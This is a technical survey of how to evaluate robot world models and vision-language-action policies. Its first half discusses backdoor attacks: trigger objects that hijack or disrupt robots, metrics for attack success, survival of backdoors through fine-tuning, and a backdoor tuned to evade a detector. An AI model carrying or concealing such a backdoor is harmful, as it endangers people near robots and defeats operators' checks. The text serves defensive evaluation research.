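The practice of reporting two numbers for a backdoor comes from image classification. BadNets, a 2017 study, examined classifiers that label ordinary pictures correctly but mislabel any picture containing a small trigger. The first number is accuracy on clean pictures, which measures how well such a classifier passes for a normal one. The second is the share of triggered pictures that get the attacker's label, which measures how often the attack succeeds.

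*BadVLA* (2025) applied the idea to vision-language-action models. It combines both numbers in one attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{S^{0}_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{S^{0}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the backdoored policy's task success rate with or without the trigger, and $S^0$ is the original policy's rate under the same condition. With a red mug as the trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded in 95–100% of simulated tasks without the mug and in 0–5% with it, and the formula gave an average of 97.8%. Two simpler attacks made the policy fail completely, with or without the trigger, and both scored 0%. That score is sensible, since nobody would deploy a robot with such a policy.

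However, the single score can obscure how the policy behaved with and without the trigger. In one task, picking up a can, the backdoored policy failed every time the trigger was present but scored only 87.5%, because its success rate without the trigger had dropped from 80% to 70%. The score can also include failures that would have happened without the trigger. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested a BadVLA policy on a group of tasks in which the original policy succeeded 95.5% of the time. The backdoored policy succeeded in 75.5% of runs without the trigger and 67.8% with it. The trigger lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, but the attack success rate under the formula is 22.9%. Publishing the four success rates beside the score avoids both problems.

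The formula also counts any failure as a success for the attacker, whatever the arm did instead. Benchmarks for these policies do report attack success at the level of actions, according to Liu and colleagues' July survey. The survey lists AttackVLA (2025) as one such benchmark, with ready-made attacks, metrics and protocols.

### A backdoor in the world model alone

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered only the world model and left the decision module, which chooses actions, unchanged. They tested DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which act through trained policies, and TD-MPC2, which searches for a plan at every step. The tasks included walking, opening a drawer and turning a key, with two tasks from each of four simulated benchmarks (TD-MPC2 ran on three of them). The trigger was a coloured ball that nothing could collide with, and it was visible to the camera for about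 16% of each episode.

The study defines its measures as follows:

- Clean return is the return without the trigger.
- Task success is the share of episodes that end with the task complete.
- Task degradation is the share of clean performance lost when the trigger appears. It uses return on the DeepMind Control benchmark, which has no yes-or-no success signal, and task success on the others.
- Action error is the distance between the action the agent took and the one the attacker wanted, measured both while the trigger is visible and for an equally long period afterwards. Zero means an exact match.

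This table gives some of the main results, each averaged over two tasks. Agents without the backdoor had action errors of about 0.75 to 1.2 while the trigger was visible.

| Agent and benchmark | Clean return, original | Clean return, backdoored | Task degradation | Error with trigger visible | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, DeepMind Control | 817 | 818 | 45% | 0.030 | 0.138 |
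| R2-Dreamer, DeepMind Control | 809 | 800 | 47% | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| R2-Dreamer, RoboDesk | 394 | 397 | 90% | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 950 | 953 | 18% | 0.217 | 0.866 |
| TD-MPC2, RoboDesk | 313 | 398 | 6% | 0.094 | 0.981 |

The backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of the original clean return in every setting. An operator who tested the decision module would have found nothing wrong, because the attack had not changed it.

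On RoboDesk, where an arm pushes buttons, the attacker controlled TD-MPC2 much more precisely than R2-Dreamer, but TD-MPC2 lost 6% of its successes and R2-Dreamer lost 90%. TD-MPC2 went back to its task once the trigger, a ball, had gone. Task degradation depends heavily on how long the trigger is visible. When TD-MPC2 had to spin an object with a simulated finger, degradation was 18% if the ball appeared briefly mid-episode and 99.8% if it stayed throughout. A low figure from a brief exposure is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do by leaving the ball in place.

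Each condition had only ten episodes, so some of the percentages are unreliable. On MyoSuite, a benchmark of simulated hands, the original R2-Dreamer lost 25% of its successes when the ball appeared, and the backdoored version lost 50%. Chance or distraction could therefore explain half of the backdoored version's loss. TD-MPC2's clean return on RoboDesk rose by 27% after the backdoor was added, perhaps because of the additional training. This gain could hide some damage from the backdoor, so a clean model given the same additional training would be a fairer comparison. The action errors are stronger evidence, because the gaps between original and backdoored agents are large and each episode includes many decisions.

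Huang and colleagues also define a false-trigger rate, the share of decisions without the trigger that fall within 0.1 of the attacker's action. For DreamerV3 on the finger task, it was at most 0.05%. An episode of this task has about 500 decisions, so at a rate of 0.05%, about 22% of episodes would contain at least one such decision if they occurred independently. A single odd action rarely matters much, and a normal agent sometimes takes the attacker's action because it suits the task, so the evaluator should compare the rate with that of the original model. The evaluator also needs to report the rate beside the result with the trigger, because a backdoor that never works has a false-trigger rate close to zero too.

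### Disruption and control

A robot that collapses when it sees the trigger has failed, but the attacker may have had no say in what it did. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, separate these outcomes with a step-level success rate. For each step with the trigger present, they compare the direction of the agent's action $a_t$ with that of the attacker's target $a^\star$, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. A step counts as controlled if the cosine is above 0.8:

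$$\text{step-level success}=\frac{\text{triggered steps with }\cos(a_t,a^\star)>0.8}{\text{all triggered steps}}$$

They altered a world model, then trained a new policy on it using only clean data, as an unsuspecting operator would. They repeated the experiment with parts of the attack removed. The table shows three versions for a simulated walker.

| Version of the attack | Return without trigger | Return with trigger | Step-level success |
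|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 961 | 42 | 100% |
| One component removed | 943 | 41 | 0% |
| A different component removed | 952 | 942 | 0% |

The first two versions are equally successful when judged by return alone. In the first, the walker carried out the attacker's action at every step. In the second, its performance dropped just as badly, but it never followed the attacker's direction closely. A thief who wants a robot to drive to a particular door needs the first kind of backdoor, while a saboteur could use either. The uncontrolled version may be no safer for a person standing next to the robot.

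The step-level rate also has limitations. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, and the measure ignores the size of the action, so a weak action in the right direction counts as full control. TrojanWorld's action error accounts for size. Averaging over a robot's joints can also hide partial control. When Riaño and colleagues attacked a walking task and the operator then trained the policy to run instead, the average cosine was only 0.33. Four of the six joints followed the attacker almost exactly, but the other two moved the opposite way. The return fell from 445 to 40.

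Riaño and colleagues also showed the trigger to policies and planners built on clean world models. A clean walker scored 940 with or without it. The success rate of a clean planner steering a two-jointed arm fell from 81% to 52%, although its actions showed no tendency towards the attacker's target. The backdoored planner, after similar training on clean data, fell from 81% to 8%. Subtracting the clean planner's 29-point drop from this 73-point drop leaves about 44 points for the backdoor. Riaño and colleagues attribute the failures that remain after retraining to the backdoor and not to the unfamiliar image, which is fair for the walker but only partly true for the arm.

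### Measuring concealment

One way to measure a backdoor's concealment is to run a detector and record how often it finds the trigger. This hit rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags every image finds every trigger. The evaluator should first fix the share of clean images that may be flagged, set the detector's threshold to meet it, and then measure the hit rate on triggered images. Liu and colleagues' survey of agents built on foundation models includes the detector's hit rate among the measures of stealth that an attack study should report.

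Papers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently in use. Suppose one detector gives 80% of triggered images a higher score than any clean image and guesses on the rest. Another gives every triggered image a higher score than 90% of clean images but a lower score than the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about 80% of triggered images and the second catches none.

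In the invented warehouse test, the evaluators set their detector's threshold so that 100 of 10,000 clean images raise an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of 500 images showing the sign, 350 raise an alarm, so the hit rate is 70%. But if the camera takes ten images a second, a 1% rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To allow only one per eight-hour shift, the evaluators would need a rate of 1 in 288,000 images, and 10,000 clean images are far too few to set a threshold that strict.

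The rarity of the trigger, which Liu and colleagues list under stealth in their July survey, also affects how useful the detector is. If the sign appears in 1 of every 100,000 images, a million images contain about ten triggered ones. The detector finds seven of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,400 is real and staff would soon stop checking them.

Rarity also determines how likely ordinary testing is to include the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one run in a thousand, 400 runs have a 33% chance of including it, and evaluators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. They would still have to notice one strange run among thousands. An attacker who can carry the object into the warehouse can present the trigger deliberately.

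How well a detector works depends heavily on the trigger and on the attacker's preparation. Riaño and colleagues adapted a detection method called STRIP, which mixes each incoming image with ordinary ones and checks whether the planner's first action stays the same. It achieved an AUC of 1.00 for a conspicuous patch but 0.72 for a faint change spread over the image. A faster version, which examines the model's internal representation of the image, reached 1.00 on both. When the researchers changed the backdoor to evade this version, its AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded in at least 96% of triggered episodes. Evaluators therefore also need to test detectors against attacks designed to evade them.

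### What a clean score shows about a downloaded model

An operator who downloads a world model has no list of triggers to try, so they usually rely on its score on ordinary tasks. A good score shows that the model works in situations like those tested, and a low score can expose a clumsy backdoor. In one of Riaño and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged robot's clean return was 519 with the backdoored model and 697 with a clean one. But an operator would need a clean model for comparison to recognise 519 as low, and people usually download a model because they don't have one.

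More careful checks on clean data help somewhat. Riaño and colleagues compared four backdoored world models with seven separately trained clean ones on how accurately they reconstructed images and predicted the next step. One of the four stood out, and the other three were within the normal range on every measure. With only four models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. A scanner that searches the model itself for a trigger did no better as a general test. Without inside knowledge of the attack, it scored backdoored models at 0.66–0.95 and clean models at 0.28–0.95, so no threshold separated them reliably.

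A high score on clean tests can't rule out a backdoor. Two models that behave identically in every tested situation get identical scores, even if one drives into people when it sees a yellow umbrella. More clean runs reduce uncertainty about ordinary situations but show almost nothing about how the model reacts to an object that none of them contains. Operators therefore also need evidence about where the model came from, such as who trained it, on which data, and whether the downloaded file is the one the developer released. Such records can expose tampering after release, but they help little if the developer planted the backdoor.

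### Persistence through further training

Operators commonly fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on their own data. Some hope that this will also remove anything harmful. The simplest measure of whether it does is the attack's success after fine-tuning divided by its success before. In the invented test, the altered robot drove to the loading door in 340 of 400 runs with the sign. Suppose it does so in 255 of 400 after fine-tuning on clean warehouse data. The persistence ratio is

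$$\frac{255/400}{340/400}=0.75$$

The evaluators should report both rates beside the ratio, because a backdoor that goes from 4% to 3% also has a persistence of 0.75. They also need to report how much fine-tuning they did and how it affected ordinary deliveries.

Zhou and colleagues designed a backdoor for vision-language-action models to survive users' clean fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, its average attack success rate was 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot arm, which knocked objects over, covered them with a towel or put them in a box. In their tests, BadVLA's rates were 38.8% and 36.6%. These rates use the combined formula, so the plain task success rates are a useful check. Across four groups of simulated tasks, their own backdoored policy completed the task in 95% of runs without the trigger and about 3% with it.

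This seems to contradict *BadVLA*, which claims that its backdoor is robust to fine-tuning. This may be partly because the studies differ in who controls the training. Zhou and colleagues say that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, whereas the attacker in their own tests loses access once the model is released. Measured against BadVLA's published 96–98%, about a third of its effect survived in Zhou and colleagues' main simulated tests, though this figure is rough because the two studies used different training set-ups. The July survey by Liu and colleagues found no reusable collection of backdoored models that researchers could use to settle such disagreements.

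Vision-language-action models have no separate world model, so the results of Riaño and colleagues are more relevant to a robot like the one in the warehouse. With the planner that steers the two-jointed arm, fine-tuning the world model on clean data reduced the attack's step-level success from 95% to 39%, a persistence of 0.41. But the disruption did not shrink. The trigger lowered task success by 67 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 73 afterwards. An evaluator who measured only the attacker's control would report that fine-tuning had removed more than half of the backdoor, although the robot still failed nearly every time the trigger appeared.

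The walker's step-level success stayed at 100% after the same kind of fine-tuning. Much more aggressive training eliminated the gap between its clean and triggered returns, but left them at 648 and 670, far below the original 961. The same aggressive training reduced a clean model's return to 156, so the outcome of this training is hard to predict. With less clean data, it ruined both models.

### Effects after the trigger has gone

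Persistence can also mean that the planted behaviour continues after the trigger disappears. The two studies of world models differ on this. In *When the World Lies*, the arm's average cosine was 0.88 while the trigger was visible and 0.06 afterwards, and the arm still finished its task in every episode. In *TrojanWorld*, DreamerV3 often kept following the attacker after the trigger disappeared. Its average cosine over the rest of the episode was still 0.95 on the finger task, while on two robot-arm tasks it declined gradually and averaged about 0.7.

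The agent's memory explains some of this. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry an internal state forward from step to step, whereas TD-MPC2 plans from a short window of recent images, and its action error was nearly back to normal once the ball had left that window. But memory doesn't explain all of it, because the walker in *When the World Lies* also used DreamerV3 and recovered when the trigger disappeared. Huang and colleagues set out to produce a lasting effect, so their results show that such an effect is possible but not that every backdoor will have one.

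A task failure can also last after the attacker's control of the robot ends. A robot that recovers fully a second later may still have dropped the box it was carrying. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the arm had already completed its task when the trigger appeared, and the attack made it undo the result.

Runs that end early make persistence harder to measure. In the invented test, suppose that ten seconds after the sign has left the robot's view, 204 of the 340 hijacked robots are still heading for the loading door, 96 have resumed their deliveries, and 40 have reached the door, which ended their runs. Dividing 204 by the 300 robots still moving gives a persistence of 68%. Dividing by all 340 gives 60%, but treats the 40 as if they had recovered, when they are the attacker's clearest successes. Counting them as successes gives 244 of 340, or 72%. Huang and colleagues average over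 the episodes still running at each step, so their measure could understate the persistence of a backdoor that ends its worst episodes quickly.

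## Measuring the quality of predictions

The evaluator can compare the world model's predictions, saved before each move, with what happened. The most direct comparison measures the size of the error. For a robot that plans, the error's effect on the choice of plan matters more, and a large error does not always lead to a worse one.

### Error after one step and after many

One-step error is the average distance between the predicted next state and the real one when the model starts from a fresh observation. For the error after $k$ steps, the model gets no new observations and builds each prediction on the previous one:

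$$e_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+k}-s^{(i)}_{t+k}\right\|$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts, and the bars stand for a distance, such as the metres between a worker's predicted and real positions.

Suppose every step adds 1 cm of new error and multiplies the existing error by 1.1. After 20 steps the error is

$$1+1.1+1.1^2+\dots+1.1^{19}=\frac{1.1^{20}-1}{0.1}\approx 57\ \text{cm}$$

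After 10 steps the prediction error is 16 cm, which a robot with a 0.5 m distance rule could allow for with a safety margin. After 20 steps the error is more than 0.5 m, compared with 20 cm if the errors added up without growing.

A second model might add only 0.5 cm of error per step but multiply earlier error by 1.2. It is more accurate than the first model for the first 13 steps, but its error reaches 93 cm after 20. Someone comparing one-step errors would pick this model, which is the wrong choice for a planner that looks 20 steps ahead.

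Measuring the quality of a prediction requires comparing it with the actual outcome of the same actions. A robot that replans every second abandons most of each plan, so its log contains no actual outcome for the later steps. To get those outcomes, the evaluator has to restore the simulator to its state at the moment of prediction and run the whole plan.

Latent models predict lists of numbers with no physical unit, so their errors are comparable only between models that share an encoder (the part that turns images into numbers). If one model's numbers are twice as large as another's, its squared error is four times as large, even if both predictions are equally useful. A model that encoded every scene as the same list would have no error at all. To compare models with different encoders, the evaluator can train a separate network to estimate positions from the lists, but that network adds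 its own errors.

### Splitting the error by hazard

A single average also hides errors at the moments that matter for safety. For example, if the warehouse model's error were 2 cm in the 95% of steps with nobody nearby and 40 cm in the other 5%, the average would be 3.9 cm. The evaluator should report errors separately for each horizon and each kind of hazard, such as contact, near-collision or a person stepping out from behind a rack, along with the number of cases. The hazard labels have to come from the real positions, because labels based on the predictions would count a moment when the model missed the person as an empty aisle.

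The direction of the error matters too. A prediction that puts a worker 40 cm too far away can lead to a collision, while one that puts her 40 cm too close leads to an unnecessary detour. Both errors add the same amount to an average of absolute errors, so the evaluator should also report the predicted distance minus the real one.

When several futures are possible, squared error can favor a prediction that is certain to be wrong. If a worker is equally likely to step 1 m left or 1 m right, a model that always predicts the same side has an average squared error of 2 m², while a model that predicts she will stay in the middle has an average of 1 m². Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring the probabilities the model assigns to the possible outcomes, which tests its calibration.

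### What image and video scores compare

Many world models predict camera frames, and researchers often judge them with scores borrowed from image and video generation. Three are common.

| Score | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), higher is better | A predicted frame and the real one, pixel by pixel | Where in the picture the error lies |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), lower is better | The features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two frames | Small objects that barely change the features, and distances in metres |
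| Fréchet video distance (FVD), lower is better | The statistics of features from a set of generated videos and a set of real ones | Whether each video matches its own action |

For images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared pixel error. Suppose a worker covers 1% of the image and the prediction leaves her out, so only those pixels are wrong, each by 100 levels. The MSE is $0.01\times100^2=100$ and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. A prediction that shows her correctly but makes the whole image 10 levels too bright gets the same score.

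FVD compares the whole set of generated videos with the whole set of real ones, so it doesn't measure whether each generated video matches the robot's actions. A model could show a left turn whenever the robot turns right, and a right turn whenever it turns left, and still get a perfect score.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that FVD and similar scores don't capture how the video responds to precise actions. They generate a video from the same actions as a real recording and measure the pixel error between the two, both over the whole frame and over the robot arm or the objects alone. In their check, people judged every video with an error below 0.02 to be a good simulation. To measure the error over a worker in a warehouse, the evaluator would have to outline her in the real frame, because the predicted frame may omit her.

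### Changing the action

Even a good match on recorded actions is limited evidence, because a model can ignore the commanded action and still predict well if the recorded robot nearly always drives straight on. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore treats sensitivity to interventions as a separate capability from producing a long rollout.

To test it, the evaluator starts twice from the same saved state, with actions $a$ and $a'$, and compares the predicted difference between the outcomes with the real one:

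$$\text{effect error}=\left\|\left(\hat{s}^{\,a'}-\hat{s}^{\,a}\right)-\left(s^{a'}-s^{a}\right)\right\|$$

Suppose driving straight and swerving left put the warehouse robot in positions 0.8 m apart after two seconds, but the model's two predictions are 0.1 m apart in the same direction. The effect error is 0.7 m, although each prediction may be off by only 0.35 m.

*SyncWorld* (2026) uses a simple version of this test. It commands a robot arm to move along or turn about one axis at a time and checks that the predicted image changes in the right direction. On an arm absent from the training data, the generated videos mostly followed the commands. A version without visual calibration was less consistent on this test, though it had scored close to the full model on several numerical tests.

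The test can also run in reverse, from outcome to action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) takes 10,000 recorded steps and searches near each recorded action for a different action that the model predicts would fit the observed outcome better. It then restores the simulator's state and executes the alternative. If the alternative leads to a different outcome, a planner aiming for the observed one could choose the wrong action.

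The test set should include separate cases for failed actions. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world model often showed a task as completed after the robot's grasp had failed. Further training on counterfactual actions (ones that differ from those in the recordings) reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A warehouse model with the same fault might predict that a robot that brakes too late will still stop in time.

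### Checking consistency

Consistency tests check whether a prediction contradicts itself or the laws of physics. They can reveal some faults without a real outcome to compare with, so they are useful for situations that are too dangerous to stage.

Temporal consistency means that objects persist. If a predicted robot turns away from a stack of boxes and back, the stack should still be there. *ProWorld* compared four models side by side after about 20 seconds of simulated work and found disappearing objects and misplaced grasps. Physical consistency means that solid objects don't pass through each other and boxes don't start moving before something touches them. In one example from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and the paper lists contact with small objects as a remaining weakness.

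Causal consistency is whether a world model predicts the right changes from each action. Changing the robot's speed should change the predicted time it reaches a crossing, but it should not change the colour of the floor or make a worker who can't see or hear the robot disappear. The evaluator can vary one action at a time and list everything else that changes in the prediction.

Passing these tests is necessary but proves little about accuracy. For example, a rollout in which the aisle stays empty throughout is consistent, but it is wrong if a worker is standing there.

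### From accuracy to selection regret

A planner uses predictions to compare plans, so the evaluator should test that comparison directly. The evaluator fixes a set of candidate plans, has the model score them, and then carries out each one in an independent reference, usually a simulator. *MA-WAM* (2026) restores the simulator to the same state before each candidate, so that differences in outcome come from the plans. Selection regret is the value of the best plan in the set minus the value of the plan the model chose, with both values measured in the reference.

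In the following example, higher values are better.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Mean error | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | – | B is best | – |
| First model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.28 | A | 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | B | 0 |

The first model is wrong by 0.70 about plan A and nearly right about the others. It chooses A and loses 0.60. The second model's predictions are all 0.30 above the reference values. Its mean error is larger, but it ranks the plans correctly and loses nothing.

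*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) divides regret by the average regret of a random choice, so that 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means doing no better than chance. In the example, a random choice would lose 0.23 on average, so the first model's normalised regret is 2.6.

The second model's constant error doesn't change how it ranks the routes, but it can be dangerous when a safety checker uses a fixed limit. If a model adds 0.30 m to every predicted distance, the checker can permit a pass at 0.3 m, which is too close, because the model predicts 0.6 m. Regret doesn't reflect this error, so it can't replace the signed error.

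Regret also depends on the candidate plans. Low regret means that the model chose well among them, but they may all be bad. In an example from *pico-WAM* (2026), two models chose from the same 256 plans for pushing a block. Neither chosen plan moved the block, though one brought the agent closer to it.

For the hypothetical warehouse robot, the evaluators could take the 20 clean runs with a violation and carry out every route the planner had considered at its last decision. Suppose that in 14 runs a rejected route would have kept the 0.5 m distance, and in 6 runs none would have. The 14 runs suggest a fault in the predictions or in how the planner scored them. In the other 6, a perfect world model could not have helped at that moment, because none of the routes the planner considered was safe.

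### When lower error improves planning

In trained models, too, more accurate predictions do not always lead to better choices. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave two families of latent models extra training on five simulated tasks, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. At each test state, they ran 128 candidate plans in the simulator. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations, by up to 30%, but the chosen plans did not always improve. At best, the extra training closed 57% of the gap in quality between the plans chosen before it and those that perfect predictions would have selected, and at worst it widened that gap by 17%.

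Prediction error, measured on a separate set of states, fell by 23% in each of two combinations. In the final test, the better predictions closed 57% of the gap when the task was to push a T-shaped block, but only 8% when it was to move a cube, which could be chance.

This happens because, as in the worked example, an error shared by all the candidates barely affects their order. Lu and colleagues remove the shared error by shifting and rescaling the predicted costs to fit the real ones as closely as possible, and call the remaining error the decision-relevant residual. If the largest remaining error is $D$, the chosen plan's real cost is at most $2D$ higher than the best plan's, since the chosen plan can turn out at most $D$ worse than predicted and the best plan at most $D$ better. They found that reductions in an averaged version of this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements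 in choices, compared with 0.61 for ordinary prediction error.

*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) also found that models with similar one-step errors could have very different regret over five-step plans. In *AD-WM* (2026), the model with the lowest prediction error had the lowest planning success, although the models' errors were not on a common scale. Lower regret correlated with higher success across 15 trained models (0.86). The best model kept the best candidate plan 13.5% of the time, less often than the worst model (19.8%), but this does little harm if the alternatives are almost as good. How often a model finds the best plan is therefore a poor substitute for regret.

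A high success rate does not prove that a model chooses well either. Zhang and Li ran a planner in a simulated maze, where it reached the goal in 91% of 144 episodes. They then had it make a single plan without revising it, and carried out every candidate plan left at the end of its search. The model's top-ranked plan succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a randomly picked one in 76.9%. The long search had left mostly good candidates, so the final choice made little difference. After a short search, the top-ranked plan succeeded in 56.2% of episodes and a random one in 34.0%, but the model still often passed over a successful plan, since 90.3% of episodes had at least one.

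The scoring rule can also cause regret. To separate its effect from that of the predictions, Zhang and Li replaced each predicted outcome with the real one and left the scoring rule unchanged. In the maze, normalised regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so the predictions had caused most of it. In a block-pushing task, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because the rule misjudged how close even the real outcomes were to the goal.

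### Whether better-looking predictions help

*World-in-World* bases its finding that controllability matters more than visual quality on a task in which an agent had to identify a partly hidden object by moving around it. In 551 episodes, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a general video generator that takes text prompts. Training the generator on recorded actions and their results raised the success rate to 62.6%.

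This is reasonable evidence that following commands matters, with two qualifications. The controllability score was one minus the LPIPS distance between predicted and real images under matching actions, so it still measures image similarity. Also, Runway Gen4, a commercial generator controlled by text alone, had the highest success rate in that comparison, at 64.8%.

Gains were smaller when a robot arm had to touch things. The best world model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more episodes out of 200, when a vision-language model proposed the plans. When a weaker policy proposed them, success rose from 24.0% to 44.7%. How useful a world model appears therefore depends partly on what proposes the plans.

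*WorldArena* (2026) also found more accurate predictions with control by actions than with control by text when it tested two versions of the Cosmos-Predict 2.5 model. The version controlled by actions scored 0.29 for trajectory accuracy, and the version controlled by text scored 0.08.

### Ranking policies inside a world model

Developers also use world models to compare policies without running them all on a real robot. This works only if success rates inside the model agree with real ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures only how well their rankings agree. Neither detects a constant error, so the average gap in percentage points should also be reported.

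The Veo evaluation adds the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weighs ordering mistakes by their size. For each policy, it finds the wrongly ordered partner whose real success rate differs most, and it averages those differences:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\left|R_i-R_j\right|\quad\text{over wrongly ordered pairs } i,j$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 78% and 30% of real trials. A predicted ranking that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 0.013, and one that swaps the last two has an MMRV of 0.32. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

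Studies differ in how they use the policy. In a closed-loop test, the policy reacts to the generated images, so the model's errors can cause it to choose the wrong actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) instead uses an easier test, feeding its model recorded actions from real trials. *DreamTrue* does the same with actions from simulated trials. Studies also differ in the reference they use. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *BWM* (2026) compare their models with a conventional simulator.

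| Study | What it compared | Reference | Actions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy in several kinds of altered scene | Real robot | Closed loop | Pearson 0.86, MMRV 0.06 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | Real robot | Closed loop | Pearson 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 trials each | Real robot | Recorded | Pearson 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |
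| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies, 300 starts each | Simulator | Closed loop | Pearson 0.99, average gap 2.8 points |
| *BWM* | 5 policies | Simulator | Closed loop | Pearson 0.978 |
| *DreamTrue* | 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | Simulator | Recorded | Spearman 0.94, average gap 7.1 points |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models against each other. *BWM* reports a correlation of 0.986 for a model called Ctrl-World, while *ProWorld* reports 0.33 for the same model. With only five policies, even a correlation of 0.978 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.999. A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies' success rates differ widely, as in *PrimeSim*, where they ranged from 29% to 85%. When the Veo team gave its policies unfamiliar objects, all of them did badly and were hard to tell apart. *RoboWorld* (2026), which compared eight policies with a real-robot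 leaderboard, found that the correlation improved as the number of trials grew.

Several models make policies look closer in performance than they are. The comparison model in *PrimeSim* rated the three strongest policies 12 to 18 points too low, and *DreamTrue*'s baseline rated weak ones too high. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were on the real robot. Quevedo and colleagues' model, now called WorldGym, preserved the order of the policies but undervalued familiar actions and overvalued unfamiliar ones, which is more worrying for safety. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. An evaluator should therefore include at least one policy unlike those used to build the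 simulator.

The judge that evaluates the videos can also cause errors. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) tests its judge separately from its world model, which shows whether a disagreement comes from the judge or the world model. In the WorldGym tests in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout. Those frames may be enough to tell whether a cup ended up on a plate, but the judge would miss an arm that struck someone's hand at frame 10 and drew back before frame 20.

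All the figures in the table concern success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator should also preserve the policies' risk profile, but its central measure is the correlation of success rates. SafeVLA-Bench ranked policies differently by safety than by success, so the warehouse evaluators would have to compare violation rates inside and outside the world model before using it to choose the safer policy.

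### Repeating the measures under attack

To measure how an attack affects predictions, the evaluator starts from one saved state and gives the model first the clean camera images and then the altered ones. The sequence of actions must be the same both times, because otherwise the robot may take a different route under attack, and that could change the prediction error. The evaluator then repeats the candidate test with a fixed set of plans to see whether the attack changes their ranking. Finally, the evaluator lets the attacked robot propose its own plans, because the attack may also prevent it from proposing good ones.

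The reference has to start from the true state and use true positions. If the evaluator compared predicted frames with later camera images that the attacker had altered, a model that predicted the attacker's false scene would appear accurate.

A defence may restore the robot's actions without restoring its predictions. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* shows that a robot can keep working while its predictions are corrupted, though that result involved no defence. A planner's choice depends mainly on which plan it ranks first, so very different predictions can lead to the same action. A defence can also override the planner, for example by sending the robot along a default route.

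Suppose that at one decision in the invented warehouse test, the clean model predicts that route A would bring the robot within 0.4 m of a worker and route B within 1.3 m, and the robot takes B. Under attack, with a defence switched on, it takes B again, but the predicted closest distances are now 3.0 m for A and 3.1 m for B because the state estimate still doesn't include the worker. A comparison of actions would count this as a full recovery. If another robot then blocks route B, the planner will switch to A, where the worker is still standing.

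## Measuring calibration and false safe approvals

A world model can give a probability, such as a 2% chance that a route will bring the robot too close to someone, or a range, such as a closest distance between 0.8 m and 1.4 m. A safety checker uses such predictions to decide whether to approve an action. The evaluator can compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes and count how often the checker approved an action that turned out to be unsafe.

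### Scoring probabilities and ranges

To check calibration, the evaluator compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Few cases get exactly the same probability, so evaluators sort the cases by predicted probability and divide them into bins. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use bins that hold equal numbers of cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and reality across the bins:

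$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{observed}(B_m)-\text{predicted}(B_m)\big|$$

$N$ is the number of cases, and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. The two quantities compared are the share of cases in that bin in which the event happened and the average probability the model gave the event in those cases.

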